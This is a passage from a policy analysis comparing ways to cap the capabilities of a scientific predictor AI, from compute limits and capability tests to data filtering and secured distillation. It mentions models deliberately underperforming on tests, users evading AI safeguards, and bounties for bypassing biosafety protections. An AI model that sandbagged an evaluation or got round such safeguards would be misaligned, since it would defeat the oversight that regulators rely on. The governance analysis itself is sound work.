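|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 8 times as much | 6.6 years |
| 2.83-fold | The study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 23 times as much | 4.4 years |
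| 6-fold | High end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 216 times as much | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1,000 times as much | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 216,000 times as much | 1.1 years |

Progress might slow under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute in larger training runs. In an example from Epoch AI, switching from an older network design to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If nobody may train larger models, such improvements will save less compute. But Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data, which developers could keep improving under any ceiling.

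Regulators can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but not indefinitely. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4.4 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, could perform that much computation in about a month. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the limit after three years would be 10²¹ FLOP, and the same chips would reach it in about 17 hours. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

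### Compute spent on running the model

A limit on training also misses the compute that people spend on getting answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in running compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a laboratory trains a science predictor with 10²⁴ FLOP and then spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer:

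10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The predictor would perform roughly as well as one trained with 600 times the compute the law allows. Ord adds that many methods stop helping beyond some limit, though developers are quickly raising that limit.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on the question. Scientist AI could use it to weigh more theories and check more arguments, which would help most when it can tell whether an argument is sound, as in mathematics. It would help less with the chemist's question about whether patients can tolerate a drug, because the data may not contain the information needed. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar pattern in the models AISI tested. Scores on hacking and programming tasks kept rising with larger budgets, but on a healthcare test every model stopped improving within its usual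 budget.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting unusually high running compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. Ord thinks this rule would be much harder to apply than existing thresholds, which identify dangerous objects, because it would depend on what each user did with the object. Inspectors would also have to watch far more places, because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

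*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. A limit on the compute used to run models could therefore work for customers of a hosted predictor, but it would do little to stop a government that had decided to break an agreement.

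A limit on training compute reduces the capability of any agent that people make from a predictor, but it may not stop them from making one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. DeepSeek's figures for R1 imply about 5%. At either figure, somebody could turn a predictor slightly under the limit into an agent without exceeding the limit.

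A compute ceiling is poorly suited to preventing misuse, because the models that design proteins and DNA are small compared with chatbots, and the ceiling treats a training run on weather data the same as one on viral genomes. Its major advantage is that two governments that distrust each other can verify it by counting chips. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, and that regulators need other rules for what happens after training.

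### Ceilings on tested capability

The other direct approach is to ban a system for what it can do, however little compute went into it. The usual tool is a *dangerous-capability test*. Evaluators pick a harm, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and work out which steps are hardest. They write questions or tasks about those steps and set a score above which the system counts as dangerous. Then they run the test with the safety filters off and often compare the results with human experts' scores.

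Better algorithms don't loosen this kind of ceiling, and it wouldn't restrict a predictor that excels at astronomy but can't make useful predictions about viruses. In principle, it therefore restricts science the least for the protection it gives.

The main weakness of a ceiling on tested capability is timing, as Scher and colleagues argued in defence of compute limits. By the time a predictor fails the test, its developer already has it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a hidden copy would fit on a portable drive. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing a predictor at intervals during training and stopping the run when its scores approached the ceiling. That would work better for capabilities that rise gradually than for those that appear suddenly, and it would miss any capabilities that scaffolding added later.

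Testers may also get less out of a model than a determined user would, a problem called *under-elicitation*. AISI gave models a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each hacking task. The best could complete tasks that take a skilled human about two hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. If a law banned any system that could complete tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, the same model would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a fixed testing budget understates capability more with each generation.

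Test results can also be wrong because of mundane scoring errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes biology tests in which some models copied a dollar sign into their answers, and the scoring software treated otherwise clear choices as missing. A regulator who didn't notice would have concluded that those models knew less than they did. A developer that wants its predictor to pass has little reason to look for such mistakes.

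Countries would also have to agree on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework for relying on measurements that don't exist, because evaluators have no agreed methods for judging cyber capability, biological capability or loss of control. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says biological capability is harder to measure than cyber capability.

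The US government has chosen to keep its cyber tests secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that sets up classified benchmarks, administered by the National Security Agency, and a voluntary review before release. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests or to deliberately underperform on the relevant questions. But China could hardly accept a treaty limit defined by a test it wasn't allowed to see.

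A ceiling could instead refer to general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 tests into one scale, using the formula

score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply scores rise, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. A law could set the ceiling at 2.65, and regulators could add harder tests when the old ones became too easy, without renegotiating the number.

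A single number, however, suits chatbots better than predictors. Ho and colleagues found that even ordinary models' results differ from what a single number would predict, with Anthropic's models doing better than expected on a programming test and worse on one involving images. If the science predictor outperformed the whole profession in pharmacology but couldn't fix a software bug, its average score would hide the capability that a regulator cared about.

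### How to test a system that only predicts

Many dangerous-capability tests require a model to break into a computer or carry out a long project. A pure predictor would score zero on these, but that score would not show how well it would perform in a loop that acts on its predictions. Regulators would need different tests, most of which they could adapt from existing ones.

Knowledge tests need the least change to work on a predictor. Beam's evaluators put each knowledge question to the model in a single turn, without tools, and ran the agentic tasks separately. To test a predictor, evaluators could turn each possible answer into a claim and ask how probable it is. They would first have to remove the guardrail, since it might withhold the answers that matter most.

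But a test based on published knowledge can't show how far a predictor has gone beyond human experts. Evaluators could instead ask about experiments that laboratories have finished but not published. The technology company G42 has planned a similar test, which would compare models trained on biological and chemical data with emerging research to see what they can predict. In the plan, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42 acknowledges that there is less research on evaluating such models than on evaluating chatbots.

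A law might ban any predictor whose average score on questions about pathogens was much better than that of the best virologists. One common scoring rule gives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the result that the laboratory found, so a lower penalty is a better score. A probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.15 bits, while answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question gets 1 bit each time. Evaluators would need fresh experiments for every round, and it wouldn't be sensible to create dangerous viruses for a test. They would have to use harmless relatives and hope that the scores carried over to dangerous viruses.

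Regulators also need to know what agent someone could build from the predictor, and the most direct way to find out is to build one. They could put the predictor in a loop with a good chatbot that proposes actions, and give it a large budget. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests models on designing biological mutations, shows how much such additions can matter. The pooled risk score was 0.359 when models answered alone and 0.475 when they could use tools over several rounds. Claude Opus 5's score rose by only 0.004, while Claude Fable 5's rose by 0.47. Models that scored low on their own tended to gain more, so testing models without tools would be most misleading for some of those that looked safest.

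A thorough regulator would go further and use, say, 1% of the original training compute to turn a copy of the predictor into an agent. That would be expensive for a large model, and the regulator would then have to guard the agent it had made.

### Different limits for different fields

A law could set a different capability limit for each field of use. The limit could be high for weather and materials but low for pathogens, since nearly everyone would worry about a superhuman designer of viruses and few about a superhuman weather forecaster.

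The United States once had a similar rule. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. Neither was a ceiling, because a company could keep training a model after reporting it. Evo 2 was far below the general threshold but would have had to be reported under the biological one.

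The word "primarily" left a large gap. A company could have trained a general science predictor with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used a tenth of it on DNA and protein sequences. That tenth, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been 90 times the biological threshold. But the company would not have had to report the model under either threshold, because the training data was mostly non-biological and the total was below 10²⁶ FLOP. To close this gap, a field limit would have to count the biological training separately.

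President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (The Conference Board, *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*), and no similar threshold has replaced the one it set. Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous biological experiments, but it applies to purely computational work only if that work involves an "entity of concern," such as a country of concern.

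A second policy, from 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers who verify customers and orders. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models, so the focus of American policy has shifted from models to materials. This should help against a poisoner or an amateur virologist no matter how good their predictor is, but it does nothing about computer attacks or people who turn predictors into agents.

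Limits on field of use can hinder science very little if the strict ones cover few models. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, some biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and deserve government evaluation, but there are currently very few of them.

Limits set by field of use are much harder to apply to a general predictor, which has no field of its own. Bengio and colleagues mention restricting a system's knowledge to one domain to reduce its cognitive ability, but the result would no longer be the science predictor. Regulators may also misjudge which fields are safe. They might well have put pure mathematics among the fields with the highest limit before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings about cryptography.

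### Filtering the training data

A government can also limit a predictor's capabilities by controlling its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on how viruses spread and cause disease in animals, and Level 3 covers the same kind of data for humans. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones.

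Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside a *trusted research environment*. They would bring their code to the data, and only outputs that passed a check could leave. The weights of any model trained there on high-hazard data would have to stay inside. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers would need the data at once.

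This goes further than asking developers to leave data out. Evo 2's developers did that voluntarily, but other researchers added back data on some of the missing viruses. Under a data rule, outsiders couldn't easily get new sensitive data to add, which would make it less risky to publish a model's weights. But Bloomfield and colleagues mainly want to control new data before it becomes widely available, and nobody can withdraw what laboratories published years ago.

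The proposal also assumes that a model can do little beyond what its training data covers. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, without the functional data that the higher levels protect. They also say they would have to revise the levels if models turned out to generalise well. A superhuman science predictor would be valuable because it generalises well, so filtering suits small biological models better than the general system for which a ceiling is being considered.

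### A secured predictor and distilled copies

An access rule allows even the most capable predictor to exist but limits who can use it and what comes out of it. Such a rule could build on Bengio and colleagues' suggestion to distil narrow models from a general Scientist AI.

Suppose the general predictor runs in a guarded building, and the chemist wants a model that predicts how compounds affect one family of enzymes. Staff in the building run the predictor on a million compounds and train a small model on the results. They test the small model, including by running it in a loop, and then give it to her. She can use it as often as she likes, but it was not trained on shipping, passwords or viruses, so an agent made from it would be incompetent at almost everything.

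Distillation can preserve much of a model's ability. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Distillation would therefore be a loophole in a compute ceiling that counted only the smaller model's compute, though under an access rule it is how most scientists would benefit from the predictor.

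A predictor's weights are easier to guard than a chatbot's in one respect, because its answers are short. A probability takes up about 8 bytes, so a million answers a day come to 8 megabytes. If the building's outgoing connection could carry only 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 270 years to send out a terabyte of weights. The distilled models would have to leave by another route, with people checking them. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

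For its restricted releases in 2026, Anthropic used safeguards and vetted users instead of making narrower versions of its models. A member of the public who gets past Fable's safeguards can therefore use the full model, while someone who gets past the safeguards on a distilled chemistry model can use only its chemistry capabilities.

People get past such safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that some users had evaded its protections, including those that block access from certain regions, though it didn't claim that the scientists involved intended harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal way round ChatGPT's biosafety protections, to find the weaknesses first.

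Companies that offer biological design tools through a website also keep the weights private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) warns that limited access can leave outsiders knowing less about what a model can do, which makes the model harder to govern. For the same reason, a secured predictor would need independent evaluators on site.

Distilled models would still allow some misuse. The poisoner from the earlier example would want the same enzyme model the chemist receives, and a group could collect narrow models that together covered most of what it needed, so staff would have to refuse some requests outright.

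An access rule also doesn't lengthen breakout time, because the government that controls the building still has an uncapped predictor. Rivals might accept a building they ran jointly, as in the consortium Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, but each would have to trust the others not to seize it.

### Ceilings that rise with a safety case

A ceiling could rise in steps. A developer could submit a safety case for the next level of capability, and if regulators accepted it, they would raise the limit, perhaps tenfold in compute. Aguirre would demand similar guarantees before anyone built a system in his strictest tier.

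For the science predictor, the case would have to show that training is very unlikely to produce hidden goals. LawZero's theorem could support that part if somebody found a way to show that dangerous predictors are rare enough. The case would also have to address what agents people could build with the predictor at the new level and how much its answers would help attackers, neither of which the theorem covers. Results from the current level are evidence about the next one, but that evidence is weakest where a new ability appears suddenly, which is a reason to keep the steps small.

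The law also has to say what happens when nobody submits a safety case. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let a regulator raise the bill's compute thresholds by rule, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That makes sense for thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but a compute ceiling meant to hold capability steady has to be lowered as algorithms improve.

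Lawmakers could schedule the cuts in advance, for example by halving the limit every eight months, and let an accepted safety case cancel or reverse them. Developers would then need a safety case to keep the limit from falling, and regulators wouldn't have to argue for every cut. Estimates of drift vary widely, so the schedule could easily be wrong, and regulators would have to check it against test results.

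This form of ceiling gives developers a reason to pay for safety research, and it could eventually restore most of what science had lost to the limit. But regulators would depend on developers for much of the evidence. Regulators who accepted a bad argument could lower the limit again, but they couldn't recall the predictors that people had already trained.

### A break-even sum and what it hides

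A regulator deciding whether to lift a ceiling might try to compare the benefits with the risk. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that lifting the ceiling adds 30 units of benefit a year, mostly from science and medicine, and that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. If p is the yearly probability of catastrophe that lifting the ceiling adds, it pays only if

p × 10,000 < 30, or p < 0.3%

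Risk accumulates even under a standard that looks this strict. A country that accepted an extra 0.3% risk of catastrophe every year would have about a 9% chance of one within 30 years.

This calculation also treats each year as a separate decision, but predictors last beyond the year they are trained. Suppose the ceiling is lifted for one year and then restored. Law-abiding users gain 30 units, but stolen copies remain and add a risk of 0.1% a year for 20 years. The total risk is about 2%, for an expected loss of 198 units. Lifting the ceiling was therefore a bad decision, even though the yearly risk stayed well below 0.3%.

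Nobody knows p, and an average of its possible values can depend almost entirely on the most pessimistic estimate. If a regulator is 90% confident that p is 0.05% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, the average is 0.545%, well over the limit. More evidence for the optimistic estimate would help only if it made the pessimistic one less likely. Bengio and colleagues say that the precautionary principle applies in this situation, where the harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown.

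The harm from a catastrophe is just as uncertain. For a terrible pandemic, 10,000 might be suitable. If the catastrophe is human extinction and the regulator sets the harm at a million, p has to be below 0.003%. The calculation also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Patients in rich countries might receive most of the new treatments, while everybody would share the risk.

Some of the omissions favour lifting the ceiling. The added risk should be net of the harm that a better predictor prevents. If conversion and misuse add 0.4% a year but stronger guardrails and defences remove 0.2%, the net added risk is 0.2% a year, and lifting the ceiling is worthwhile.

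The break-even test's biggest omission may be that it doesn't compare lifting the ceiling with other options, so lifting it could pass the test and still be the worse choice. Suppose that lifting the ceiling completely would bring 30 units of benefit a year and add a risk of 0.25%, which is an expected loss of 25 units. The expected gain is then 5 units a year. A secured predictor with distilled releases might deliver only 25 units of benefit but add a risk of 0.1%, which is an expected loss of 10 units, for an expected gain of 15 units a year.

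A regime could also combine several forms of ceiling. A compute threshold could determine which predictors regulators must test, and the test results could determine whether a developer may release a predictor, may release only distilled models, or must stop training. The table compares the forms used on their own.

| Form of ceiling | Conversion into agents | Misuse of answers | Credibility with rivals | Loss to science |
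|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Limits how capable the agent can be, but less each year as algorithms improve; misses running compute | Weak, since dangerous biological models can be small | Strongest, because inspectors can count chips | High if the limit is low, and the same for harmless fields |
| Tested capability | Good if evaluators also test the predictor in a loop | Good for harms that evaluators know how to measure | Weak without shared tests, and the model already exists when it fails | Low, if the tests pick out only dangerous abilities |
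| Limits by field | Weak, since a planner may need no restricted knowledge | Good for narrow models, poor for a general predictor | Moderate, with disputes over which field a model belongs to | Low outside the restricted fields |
| Filtered training data | Almost none | Helps against small models, less against ones that generalise well | Weak, because copies of data are hard to trace | Low for most scientists, high for some virologists |
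| Secured predictor with distilled releases | Good against outsiders, none against the owner | Good while security and screening hold | Weak unless rivals share control | Moderate, with delays and refused requests |
| Limit that rises with a safety case | As good as the evidence in the case | As good as the evidence in the case | Depends on who judges the case | High at first, then falling if developers can make the case |
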